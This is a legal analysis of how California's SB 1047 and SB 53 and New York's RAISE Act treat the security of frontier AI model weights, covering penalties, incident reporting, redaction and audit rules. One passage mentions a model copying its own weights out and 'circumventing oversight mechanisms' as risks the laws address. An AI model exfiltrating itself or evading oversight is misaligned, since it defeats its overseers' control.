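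The state's power to act before harm narrowed but did not disappear. In the spring versions, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for a violation whether or not it had hurt anyone. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a judge could order a shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

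The enrolled bill reversed this arrangement. It limited the percentage penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety, and it no longer required such harm or risk for an injunction. It also based the penalties on the cost of computing power alone.

If the Attorney General had learned that a developer kept a covered model's weights on staff laptops, the state could have fined the company under the spring text, but it could have obtained an order to move the weights only by showing imminent danger. Under the enrolled text, a court could have ordered the move at once, but a fine would have required proof of harm or imminent risk. The enrolled text was better suited to fixing a known weakness, but it gave other developers less reason to fix theirs before the state found out.

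Under SB 1047, a developer might have been fined if its violation caused the theft of its own model weights. The enrolled bill allowed fines for violations that cause "theft or misappropriation of property" and did not say that the property had to belong to someone other than the violator.

Removing the Frontier Model Division eliminated the only office that would have specialised in judging whether a developer's security was adequate. The Government Operations Agency would still have issued non-binding guidance. Incident reports and statements of compliance would have gone to the Attorney General, whose lawyers would have had to hire or borrow experts. Legislators partly compensated by starting outside audits in 2026 instead of 2028, although the auditors would no longer have needed state accreditation.

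Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, which put some at odds with their employers.

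### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised his concern as which models the bill covered, and the veto message supports this. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and he asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

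Newsom did not cite the security clause as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols, so his veto message contains no argument against a duty to protect weights as such.

Of his two main objections, the one about smaller models is a fair criticism of that duty, and legislators had made the bill more vulnerable to it in June by dropping the test of similar performance. The objection about how people use a model is much weaker here, because a thief can put a stolen model to uses its owner never allowed. A developer that sells a model only as a writing assistant has nearly as much reason to guard the weights as one that sells the same model to hospitals.

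### The working group's case for transparency

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked a group of experts to help develop guardrails for AI. The group's leaders were the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on June 17, 2025. It set out principles for legislators and took no position on particular bills.

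The report listed security practices among the subjects on which developers tell the public too little, along with how they acquire training data, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards. As a result, legislators could not tell how well a company protected its models or how it compared with others.

The group favoured transparency mainly because of this lack of evidence. Developers know far more about their models than any government does, so a legislature that prescribes detailed practices may choose the wrong ones. Public disclosure gives officials a basis for later rules and lets customers, investors and researchers compare companies. The report cited tobacco and oil companies, which knew about the dangers of their products long before they admitted them. Earlier disclosure could have brought earlier regulation.

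This argument is hard to apply to security. A company can publish full safety test results at little risk, but when it describes its defences publicly, it must leave out much of what a reader would need to judge whether they work.

The working group considered publication insufficient. It described its approach as "trust but verify" and recommended third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government. These additions are essential for weight security because an assessor can confidentially examine details that a company cannot safely publish. By July, SB 53 contained versions of all three, but legislators cut each of them back before passing the bill.

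### SB 53 between July and September 2025

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. The version the Senate passed in May 2025, by 37 votes to 0, protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, still gives the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", although Wiener had expanded the bill on July 8. His amendments drew on the working group's report and required the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

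Weight security entered SB 53 in July as one of the topics developers had to describe publicly. The provision does not include SB 1047's references to "reasonable" and "appropriate" protections or to advanced persistent threats, which had given the earlier clause its force. The committee's amendments followed in the July 17 print, and two more rounds came on September 2 and 5.

Those later amendments affected weight security mainly by changing the provisions around it. The July text called the published document a "safety and security protocol", as SB 1047 did. By September 5, the bill called it a "frontier AI framework" and required it to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, which leaves the amount of detail largely to the company.

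The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded who supported and opposed the September text of SB 53. The sponsors were the Secure AI Project and two groups that had also sponsored SB 1047, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

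In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI had made the main industry argument, that California should accept compliance with federal or European arrangements as compliance with state law so that developers would not face several overlapping regimes. Anthropic also preferred a federal law but argued that powerful AI would be developed before one passed. It said the leading developers already published similar documents voluntarily but, without a legal requirement, would be tempted to disclose less in order to compete.

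### What the cuts meant for weight security

The July version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final version requires none. Auditors have long checked whether companies encrypt data, limit access and keep proper records. Security audits are therefore less open to the common objection that AI auditing has no settled professional standards, so a company might pay a great deal for an opinion worth little. However, an audit also gives attackers one more supplier to exploit.

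Without the audit, no one outside the company routinely compares the published account with how the company handles the weights. A company could stop keeping its promise that two people must approve every export, and outsiders might not notice for years. The law's first four years would have had no audits anyway, because the requirement was to start in 2030, but legislators gave up audits for later years too.

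Whistleblowers could partly replace auditors, but legislators also narrowed whistleblower protection, removing contractors from it in the September amendments. Much of the work around weights falls to people who may not be employees, such as data-centre technicians, guards and outside security testers. Contractors can still report what they see, but SB 53 does not protect them against retaliation.

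Legislators also raised the annual revenue threshold for the duty to publish a framework from $100 million to $500 million. The case for the change is that young companies have few lawyers and compliance staff. The largest developers exceed both figures, so the change mattered for companies between them. Their weights are no less dangerous if stolen, and a smaller company may well have weaker defences. A start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money and had hardly any customers would have fallen below both thresholds, because revenue depends on sales and is a poor guide to what models a company holds.

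The maximum civil penalty fell from at least $10 million in SB 1047 to $1 million in SB 53. SB 1047 would have set the maximum for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the training run, or $10 million for a $100 million run. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. A developer could easily spend more than that on isolating the machines that hold its weights, so the fine alone gives it little financial reason to keep an expensive security promise.

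The argument for a low penalty is that the law punishes developers for departing from their own frameworks. Heavy fines would encourage them to promise as little as possible, and a vague framework is useless. But even with a small fine, a developer that commits to nothing specific runs less risk than one that describes its controls precisely.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The September amendments added an exception for a statement "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". This exception will often matter for statements about security. For example, a company may state that it encrypts every stored copy of its weights and later discover a forgotten, unencrypted checkpoint on an old server. If it had searched its systems properly before making the statement, the exception would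 probably apply. If nobody had looked, the company would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The exception covers only the ban on false statements, so the company could still have breached its separate duty to follow the framework.

Supporters of the exception can point out that, without it, lawyers would advise security staff to publish as little as possible. The drawback is that the Attorney General must now investigate what the company knew and how it checked, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files.

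Another September change took developers' assessments of risks from models they use internally out of public view, and summaries now go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Confidentiality makes sense here because a public assessment of an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities would show thieves which weights to look for. But it also prevents the public from comparing the security a company describes with the danger of the model it is guarding. Cities and counties cannot fill any of these gaps, because the same amendments barred local regulation of frontier models.

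Narrowing the incident definition probably weakened SB 53 most on weight security. Under the final text, unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

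One argument for a narrow definition is that "unauthorized access" can describe an engineer who opens the wrong folder, and an agency that receives hundreds of such reports may overlook a serious one. A second is that each report creates another record of a weakness the company may not have fixed yet. Legislators could have addressed both concerns by excluding trivial access and keeping the reports confidential, while still requiring companies to report every confirmed theft.

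SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it leads to an injury, which may come months later or which investigators may never trace to the stolen model. If developers reported a theft within days, other developers could check their own systems for the same intruder, and officials could prepare for misuse of the model. A report made after someone has been hurt can help with the investigation, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

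## SB 53's duty to describe how unreleased weights are secured

SB 53 deals with weight security in one item of a list. Section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties".

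### Four verbs and an "approach"

A developer can meet the duties to "write" and "publish" with a document alone, but "implement" requires it to put the practices it describes into effect, and "comply with" requires it to keep to them. The July 2025 text, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lacked "comply with". Under that text, though not the enacted one, a company that set up an approval system for moving weights and later let staff bypass it could have argued that it had implemented its protocol.

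The word "approaches" favours the company. The July version of the bill required a description "in specific detail" of the company's cybersecurity practices and of "how the large developer secures unreleased model weights". Legislators removed the requirement for detail and merged the two subjects, so a company now has to describe only the practices that secure unreleased weights. In September, three business groups that still wanted changes, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote that they appreciated the change in "the level of detail required". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed their letter in its analysis that month. A court that consulted this history would find it hard to read the requirement for detail back into the law.

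SB 53 sets some minimum content by defining a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. A protocol sets out what people or systems do. If a company wrote only that it takes security seriously, the Attorney General could argue that it had not published a compliant document. A page that named the main types of security control, without figures or procedures, would probably pass.

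### Which threats the item covers

SB 53's "unauthorized modification" is broader than SB 1047's "unsafe post-training modifications" and plainly covers an intruder who corrupts a model halfway through training. The item also addresses insiders more directly than SB 1047's "misuse" did, because it names internal parties. An employee who copies the weights out makes an unauthorized transfer even if their access was proper. An engineer who moves a checkpoint from a guarded cluster to a laptop against company rules has arguably transferred it too, although it never left the company.

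A model that copies its own weights out is harder to fit under this duty, because a "party" in legal writing is normally a person or an organisation. The European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act, avoids this difficulty. It treats a model's theft of its own weights as an insider threat, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. SB 53 covers part of the problem in the tenth subject on its list, catastrophic risk from internal use, which includes the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

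The item does not cover unauthorized access that leaves the weights in place and unchanged. For example, an intruder could steal an employee's login and spend a month questioning an unreleased model on the developer's own servers. The intruder might get expert help with a weapon without moving or changing any weights. SB 1047's clause covered "unauthorized access", and SB 53 uses the same words in its definition of a critical safety incident, so a court would probably treat their absence here as deliberate.

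Summaries of the law tend to obscure this gap. The Assembly committee's description and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) both present the item as protection against "unauthorized access or modification". In practice, a company can hardly explain how it prevents transfer without discussing who has access, but it doesn't have to explain how it would detect someone using a stolen login to run the model.

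SB 53 omits SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats, so a framework can describe defences against ordinary criminals without mentioning foreign intelligence services. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law's treatment of security as only "partial" because the law specifies no threat model (an account of the attackers that the defences should stop) and does not require developers to test their defences with simulated attacks. Security was still among the law's better results, as none of the ten principles in the analysis scored higher than "partial".

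The item also contains no test of whether the security is adequate, such as SB 1047's "reasonable" and "appropriate". The closest language in SB 53 is a legislative finding that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A finding explains why legislators acted but creates no duty. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so someone harmed by a developer's careless storage of weights could still sue for negligence, but the Attorney General could not seek SB 53's civil penalty for the carelessness itself.

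### The undefined word "unreleased"

SB 53 does not define "unreleased," the word that determines which weights a framework must address. On a broad reading, weights are unreleased until the developer publishes the files, so the duty covers models that the public can use only through an app or API. On a narrow reading, the duty ends when the developer deploys the model.

SB 53's definition of "model weight" also supports the broad reading. Because "model weight" is a defined term, "unreleased" in "unreleased model weights" most naturally describes the weights rather than the model. On that reading, the weights remain unreleased when a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights to itself.

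SB 53 also defines "deploy", as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so legislators could have referred to the weights of undeployed models if they had meant those. The distinction between releasing and deploying a model was familiar from the debate over SB 1047. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) criticised that bill for using "release" and "deploy" without defining either. The paper proposed defining release as handing over a model's weights and code, and deployment as running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

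The broad reading also fits the item's purpose better, because a thief gains at least as much from the weights behind a popular chatbot as from weights awaiting launch. On this reading, "unreleased" clearly serves to exempt weights that anyone can download.

The narrow reading also has a good textual argument. The same section requires a developer that deploys a model to publish a transparency report giving the model's "release date". For a model whose weights stay secret, that can only be the date when others could start using it. Courts usually presume that a word keeps its meaning within a section. The Assembly committee used the word this way when it wrote of "a transparency report for each released model", and companies routinely announce the release of models whose weights they guard. The committee also observed that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, which would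 explain why legislators singled out undeployed models.

The two readings give different results for several kinds of weights:

| Weights | Broad reading: never published | Narrow reading: not yet deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training or used only inside the company | Covered | Covered |
| Model that outside testers are evaluating before launch | Covered | Covered, because "deploy" excludes access mainly for evaluation |
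| Model that the public uses through an app or interface | Covered | Not covered |
| Internal version of that model without its refusals | Covered | Probably covered |
| Weights licensed to one customer in confidence | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Weights that anyone can download | Not covered | Not covered |

Legal commentary does little to clarify "unreleased". Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* repeat the phrase without explaining it. Latham & Watkins uses "unreleased" once and then refers to "model weights", as does the Assembly committee's summary, and METR writes of "frontier model weights". These commentators apparently did not see "unreleased" as much of a limit, but none argues for a particular reading.

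The broad reading is probably correct. Under the narrow one, a company could stop describing how it protects the weights of its most widely used model as soon as it launched the model, although the weights would be as secret and as worth stealing as before. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which weakens any claim that ambiguity should be resolved in favour of a developer facing a penalty.

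A developer can make the question matter less by how it writes its framework. It must comply with the whole framework, so if it describes protections for all its weights, it must maintain them for deployed models too, whatever "unreleased" means. To rely on the narrow reading, it would have to limit the text to models before launch, and readers would notice that limit.

### Companies and models outside the item

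Only large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they deploy a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't have to publish anything about how they secure their weights. Civil penalties, the law's main sanction, apply only to large frontier developers.

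The revenue test counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 will therefore need a framework from January 2027, and a laboratory with no sales of its own can meet the test through its parent company's revenue.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists two publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classifies only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. METR's guide, updated in July 2026, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies SB 53 governs. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, which probably explains much of the difference.

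Openly released weights fall outside the item on either reading. A large developer that plans to publish a model's weights must describe how it secures them until release. After release, the item does not cover even the developer's own copy. SB 1047 would have required protection against an intruder who replaced the official download with an altered version, but SB 53 does not require a framework to address that attack.

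The duty also doesn't cover models below the computing threshold, even if they belong to a large developer. SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model", and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, these definitions exclude a checkpoint saved halfway to the threshold. A court would probably reject that result, because the law elsewhere refers to a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which treats an unfinished model as a frontier model.

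SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal entity. If a defence contract barred a company from disclosing how it stores a particular model, the company could leave that model's security out of its public framework.

### The company's own words as the legal standard

A large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable for a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek. Whether the company's security was good enough would matter only if the company had promised good enough security in its framework.

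*Introducing SB53.info*, a post launching an annotated edition of the bill, notes that most leading developers had already published safety policies when legislators were debating SB 53. A developer could previously depart from its policy at little legal risk, but under SB 53 any sentence in the policy about weights could be the basis for a lawsuit.

The wording of a company's framework therefore affects how easily the Attorney General can prove a violation. If the framework states that no machine holding unreleased weights is connected to the internet, a single connected machine would prove a violation. If it promises to restrict internet connections "where appropriate", the Attorney General would need expert witnesses to show that a particular connection was inappropriate. If it states that the company is "working towards" isolating such machines, the company could leave them all connected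 for years and argue that the work was continuing.

All three companies might have the same security on the day they publish, but the one that described it most precisely would run the greatest legal risk. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to replace firm statements with flexible ones and to move exact procedures into internal documents outside the framework. Security staff might support them because a precise public commitment can delay a change to a better control.

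Legislators removed an audit requirement that, according to *Introducing SB53.info*, would have required an auditor to certify that a company's policy was clear enough to determine whether the company was complying with it. Under the enacted law, no one checks this before a dispute arises.

Flexible wording can also bind a company more than it intended. A developer that promises security "appropriate to the risk, including from state-backed attackers" names no specific control but commits itself to a standard much like the one in SB 1047. If its defences were weak, the Attorney General could argue that it broke its promise. The safest wording for a company is vague about both its methods and the level of protection they should achieve.

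### What discourages vague or empty promises

The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers blog posts, interviews and letters to legislators as well as the framework. A company that publishes a modest framework and then tells customers that no foreign government could steal its weights may be breaking the law, unless the claim is true or was made reasonably and in good faith.

The ban on false statements helps prevent exaggeration, but it does little to make companies disclose details, because a company that claims nothing specific has said nothing false. It may even make companies more cautious in describing their defences. Transparency reports make it somewhat harder to leave details out. For each new frontier model, a large developer must summarise the steps it has taken to fulfil its framework, so a company that promised particular protections has to account for them again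 at launch.

A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year, but it only has to update the text "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that drops a commitment to isolate machines holding weights therefore has to explain why, and critics can compare the two versions. Dropping the commitment would not excuse an earlier violation of it.

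No official has to approve a change to the framework or find its justification convincing, and the company itself first judges whether a change is material. The law also leaves unclear which text binds a company that changes its framework internally and publishes the new version four weeks later. The better reading is that the published text binds the company until then, because the company must comply with a framework that it must also publish. Otherwise, a company accused of breaking its framework could respond by producing a new version that nobody outside had seen.

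Whistleblowers make precise commitments much easier to enforce. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe the framework was breached and tells a government agency. An engineer who sees a connected machine can recognise the breach of a promise to have none, but will find it much harder to identify a breach of a promise to use "appropriate" controls, even if they think security is poor.

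SB 53 gives further protection to "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. The institute argues that "covered employees" might include anyone who works on information security. For this purpose, the law defines critical safety incidents to include unauthorized access to weights that results in the loss of property. If that reading is right, a security engineer could warn the Attorney General that a dangerous model is badly protected, even if the framework is vague. But the institute adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has violated the law.

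Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. This would make it hard for directors to deny knowing about a weakness that staff kept reporting. These protections do not cover contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* states that they do.

### Redactions and access to the full text

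A developer may redact its published framework where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 did not list cybersecurity as a separate ground for redaction, though developers could have relied on public safety to withhold much of the same material.

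Developers make the first decision about what to redact, because nobody reviews a redaction before publication. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the mid-2025 version of the bill, described redactions as entirely at the developer's discretion, but the law requires them to be "necessary". A company that blacked out its whole account of weight security to avoid embarrassment would fail that test, though an official would need to see the hidden text to know.

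SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General obtain the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 contains no equivalent, and it does not give the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, any power to demand the full framework. However, California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents when they investigate possible violations of laws they enforce. The Attorney General could probably use this power to obtain a framework, and could also request the document from the company during a lawsuit. The five-year retention rule suggests that legislators expected someone might eventually ask for it.

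Investigations normally start from some suspicion, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General routinely read every protocol. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's specific protection for the document once the state has it. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports from covered employees from the public records law, but not unredacted frameworks. The state would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for investigation files, to keep a detailed account of a company's defences secret.

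The business groups objected to the redaction rule, arguing that it would be more effective to exempt trade secrets and cybersecurity information from disclosure entirely than to make developers justify each redaction. Their concern has some basis, because even a description of what a company has hidden can tell an attacker where to look. The exception for explanations that would themselves cause harm mostly addresses this risk.

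Redaction could in principle let a company make precise commitments without helping attackers. The company might write exact rules for storing and moving weights into its framework and publish a redacted copy. The redacted rules would still bind it because they remain part of the framework. But the company gains little legally from this. If it keeps the same rules in a separate internal manual, it has nothing to redact, and breaking them does not violate SB 53 unless the framework promises to follow the manual.

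### The dispute over a legal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be inadequate as a federal standard. It quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough". One of the group's main criticisms is that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments. A developer could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group's other main criticism is that no one systematically verifies compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

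A company that admits to doing almost nothing is an extreme example, and the Attorney General would have some basis to argue that it has no framework, since the law defines a framework as a set of protocols. The criticism is stronger in the case of a company with real but insufficient security. That company complies with the weights item if it describes its controls accurately and follows them, even if any competent intelligence service could steal the weights.

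Supporters of a disclosure law reply that it is too soon to prescribe detailed rules, as Anthropic and the governor's working group had argued earlier. *Introducing SB53.info* adds that the right safety measures for AI may change within a few years. A fixed list of security controls could likewise become outdated, and companies might keep spending money on a listed control after a better one had appeared. Attackers would also know the minimum that every company had in place.

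They also argue that detailed disclosure helps attackers. If a framework named the software guarding the weights, for instance, an intruder would know which product to study for flaws. *SB 53 FAQs* acknowledges that companies could reveal holes in their internal security, and presents the redaction rule as the answer.

Both arguments are sound, but neither shows that the law should have no minimum. The first is a reason not to fix a list of controls, but a legal minimum can state the result that security should achieve and leave the methods to the company, as SB 1047's requirement of "reasonable" protections did. The EU's Code of Practice specifies which attackers security should stop. METR reports that signatories must at least aim to stop insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The methods needed to stop a criminal group will change, but the goal can stay the same. The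 second argument is a reason to keep details confidential, but a state could enforce a minimum without publishing how each company meets it.

Better arguments against a minimum are that any "reasonable" standard creates uncertainty and that California would have to pay for the expertise to judge companies' security. Companies might also do no more than a low minimum requires. The European goal does not cover state-backed attackers, who are among the most likely to want the weights. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, so they have already accepted a more definite obligation in Europe than California imposes. Meta has not signed and must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

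SB 53 has no quick way to add a minimum security standard later. From January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. That duty does not cover what a framework must contain, and only the legislature can change the definitions or the framework requirements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advances.

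Illinois has gone further on verification. METR reports that the state's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. If companies publish the same framework in every state, those audits could reveal broken promises that also violate California law. But because the auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised little about securing its weights could pass easily.

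## What the RAISE Act as passed required safety protocols to say

SB 53 lets each company decide how strong its published security commitments will be. The RAISE Act as passed also relied on a document written by the company, but it set a minimum for the protections in it. Under section 1420(12)(b) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a safety and security protocol had to describe reasonable administrative, technical or physical cybersecurity protections for the frontier models that the developer controlled. If successfully implemented, those protections had to "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorized access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors".

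### A description that had to meet a standard

Section 1420(12) listed five conditions that a document had to meet to count as a safety and security protocol, and section 1421 required large developers to implement such a protocol before deploying a frontier model. A developer whose document described inadequate protections would have broken the law even if it followed the document perfectly, because the document would not have met the definition of a protocol.

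The act therefore combined the two kinds of duty. Like SB 53, it required a company to write a description and carry it out. But a court could also have measured that description against a standard the company had not written. A company that openly kept unreleased weights on ordinary laptops might satisfy SB 53 but would probably have violated the RAISE Act as passed.

The words "if successfully implemented" meant that a protocol was judged separately from how well the developer carried it out. Suppose a protocol required all weights to be kept on machines with no internet connection, and staff connected some of those machines anyway. The protocol would still have met the standard, because it would have worked if staff had followed it, but the developer would have breached its duty to implement it. The same words meant that the Attorney General could have challenged a weak protocol based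 on its text, without waiting for a theft. Thezvi's clause-by-clause reading of the bill, *RTFB the RAISE Act*, also concluded that the state could act before any harm occurred.

Like SB 1047's security clause, the paragraph combines "reasonable" with a form of "appropriate", and neither word is defined. In *The RAISE Act*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, pointed to the "reasonable person" standard that courts already use. He said about as many people had asked him for more specific rules as had asked for less government direction. He also said the bill largely let companies grade their own homework, but that a plan announcing no interest in safety would clearly be unreasonable. His description fits the choice of security methods, which the bill left to the company. It fits the required result less well, because a court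 would have made the final decision on whether the protections reduced the risk enough.

The standard required little detail about security. A protocol had to "describe in detail" how the developer tested its models, but only to "describe" its cybersecurity protections. A court would probably have treated the difference as deliberate, since security details are riskier to publish than test methods.

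### Which attacks the protections had to address

The protections had to reduce the risk of access or misuse that leads to critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

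Many harmful thefts fall outside this definition. A rival that stole the weights to copy a product would cause neither kind of harm. A gang that robbed banks by directing a stolen model step by step would not either, even if it took several billion dollars, because people would be making the decisions. Bores said in the interview that the bill did not require developers to consider cyber risk, since "maybe that ship has sailed". But a stolen model that carried out attacks on its own could still have met the definition.

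The limit would have mattered little for the most capable models, because a developer cannot know what a thief will do with the weights, and the controls that stop a weapon-maker from stealing them also stop a competitor. It would have mattered more for a large model that could neither help make a weapon nor act on its own. Its developer could have argued that light security was enough, however valuable the weights were.

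The act did not define "sophisticated actors", whereas SB 1047 defined advanced persistent threats at some length. A podcast interviewer took "sophisticated actors" as code for countries such as China or North Korea, and Bores, the act's sponsor, replied that it meant any sophisticated state actor. "If you're applying normal corporate security to these models, you're probably not doing enough," he said. His remarks would carry little weight in court, but state intelligence agencies are sophisticated in any ordinary sense of the word, so a protocol that planned only for criminals would have been hard to defend.

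In some respects, the paragraph was broader than SB 53. It covered unauthorized access that left the weights in place, such as an intruder using the model through a stolen login. It also covered the weights of models already on sale, because it applied to all frontier models under the developer's control and did not use the word "unreleased". It did not cover copies that the public had downloaded, since the developer no longer controlled them.

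The paragraph also covered some smaller models. The act counted a model as a frontier model if a developer spent over $5 million on computing power to make it from another frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs so that it has similar abilities. Bores said the rule was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, but it also made sense for security, because a distilled model is usually a smaller file that a thief can copy faster and run on less hardware.

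### Implementing the protocol and showing it to the state

Section 1421 added two duties that did not depend on the protocol's contents. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also could not deploy a model that would create such a risk.

The safeguards duty came close to a duty to protect the weights. The definition of critical harm included harm that a developer's "storage" of a model caused or materially enabled, so the safeguards had to cover the theft of stored weights. A developer could not have defended a missing control by showing that its protocol never promised one. The ban on deployment was less suited to weight security, because the risk from keeping weights on a badly protected server may have existed for months before deployment. Deployment may still add to that risk, because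 the developer has to copy the weights onto many more machines to serve customers.

The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk". But the Attorney General could only have brought a civil case, which a judge would have decided. The objection still has some merit because no court had interpreted the phrase for AI models, and a developer might have changed its plans to avoid being the first defendant.

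The New York act was less clear about how long the duty to implement lasted. Like the July 2025 text of SB 53, it required developers to "implement" the protocol but did not add "comply with", so a company that relaxed its controls after a launch could have argued that it had already met the duty. The better reading is that the duty continued. "Deploy" included using a model, which goes on while the model is in service. The act also required developers to review their protocols every year in light of new capabilities and industry best practices, which would serve little purpose if they could ignore the results.

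Developers had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. They could redact these copies where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy or legally confidential information. As in SB 1047, cybersecurity was not a separate ground for redaction.

Both offices could also have requested the protocol, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A company might have been able to redact classified information, but it could not have withheld its security arrangements as trade secrets. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no such right. New York's officials could have compared every developer's security plan, which would have helped them judge what was reasonable.

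That access created its own risk, since a collection of such plans would be a valuable target for the same attackers. The act set no rules for how the state should store the plans and did not specifically exempt them from public-records requests. But New York's general records law exempts trade secrets and information that would endanger a company's computer security, so a request for the plans would probably have failed.

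### Weights before deployment

Developers had to fulfill all these duties "before deploying" a model, and the act's definition of "deploy" excludes training, developing and evaluating it. A thief can steal a checkpoint months before deployment. SB 1047 would have required protection before training began, but the RAISE Act as passed set no equivalent deadline.

The gap was widest for a company training its first frontier model. Suppose a start-up spent $300 million on a model and then tested it for six months. The act would not have required a protocol or safeguards until the start-up deployed the model, so storing the weights with no security would not have violated the act, even if someone stole them during testing. The start-up would already have been a large developer, however, because it had finished training a frontier model and spent over $100 million. It would have had to report the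 theft within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

A company that already had one model in service needed a protocol describing protections for the "frontier models" within its control. These would have included a finished model that was still in testing. It is less clear whether they included a half-trained model, because the act's definition of a frontier model, like SB 53's, leaves doubt about whether it covers checkpoints saved before the training run passes the computing threshold.

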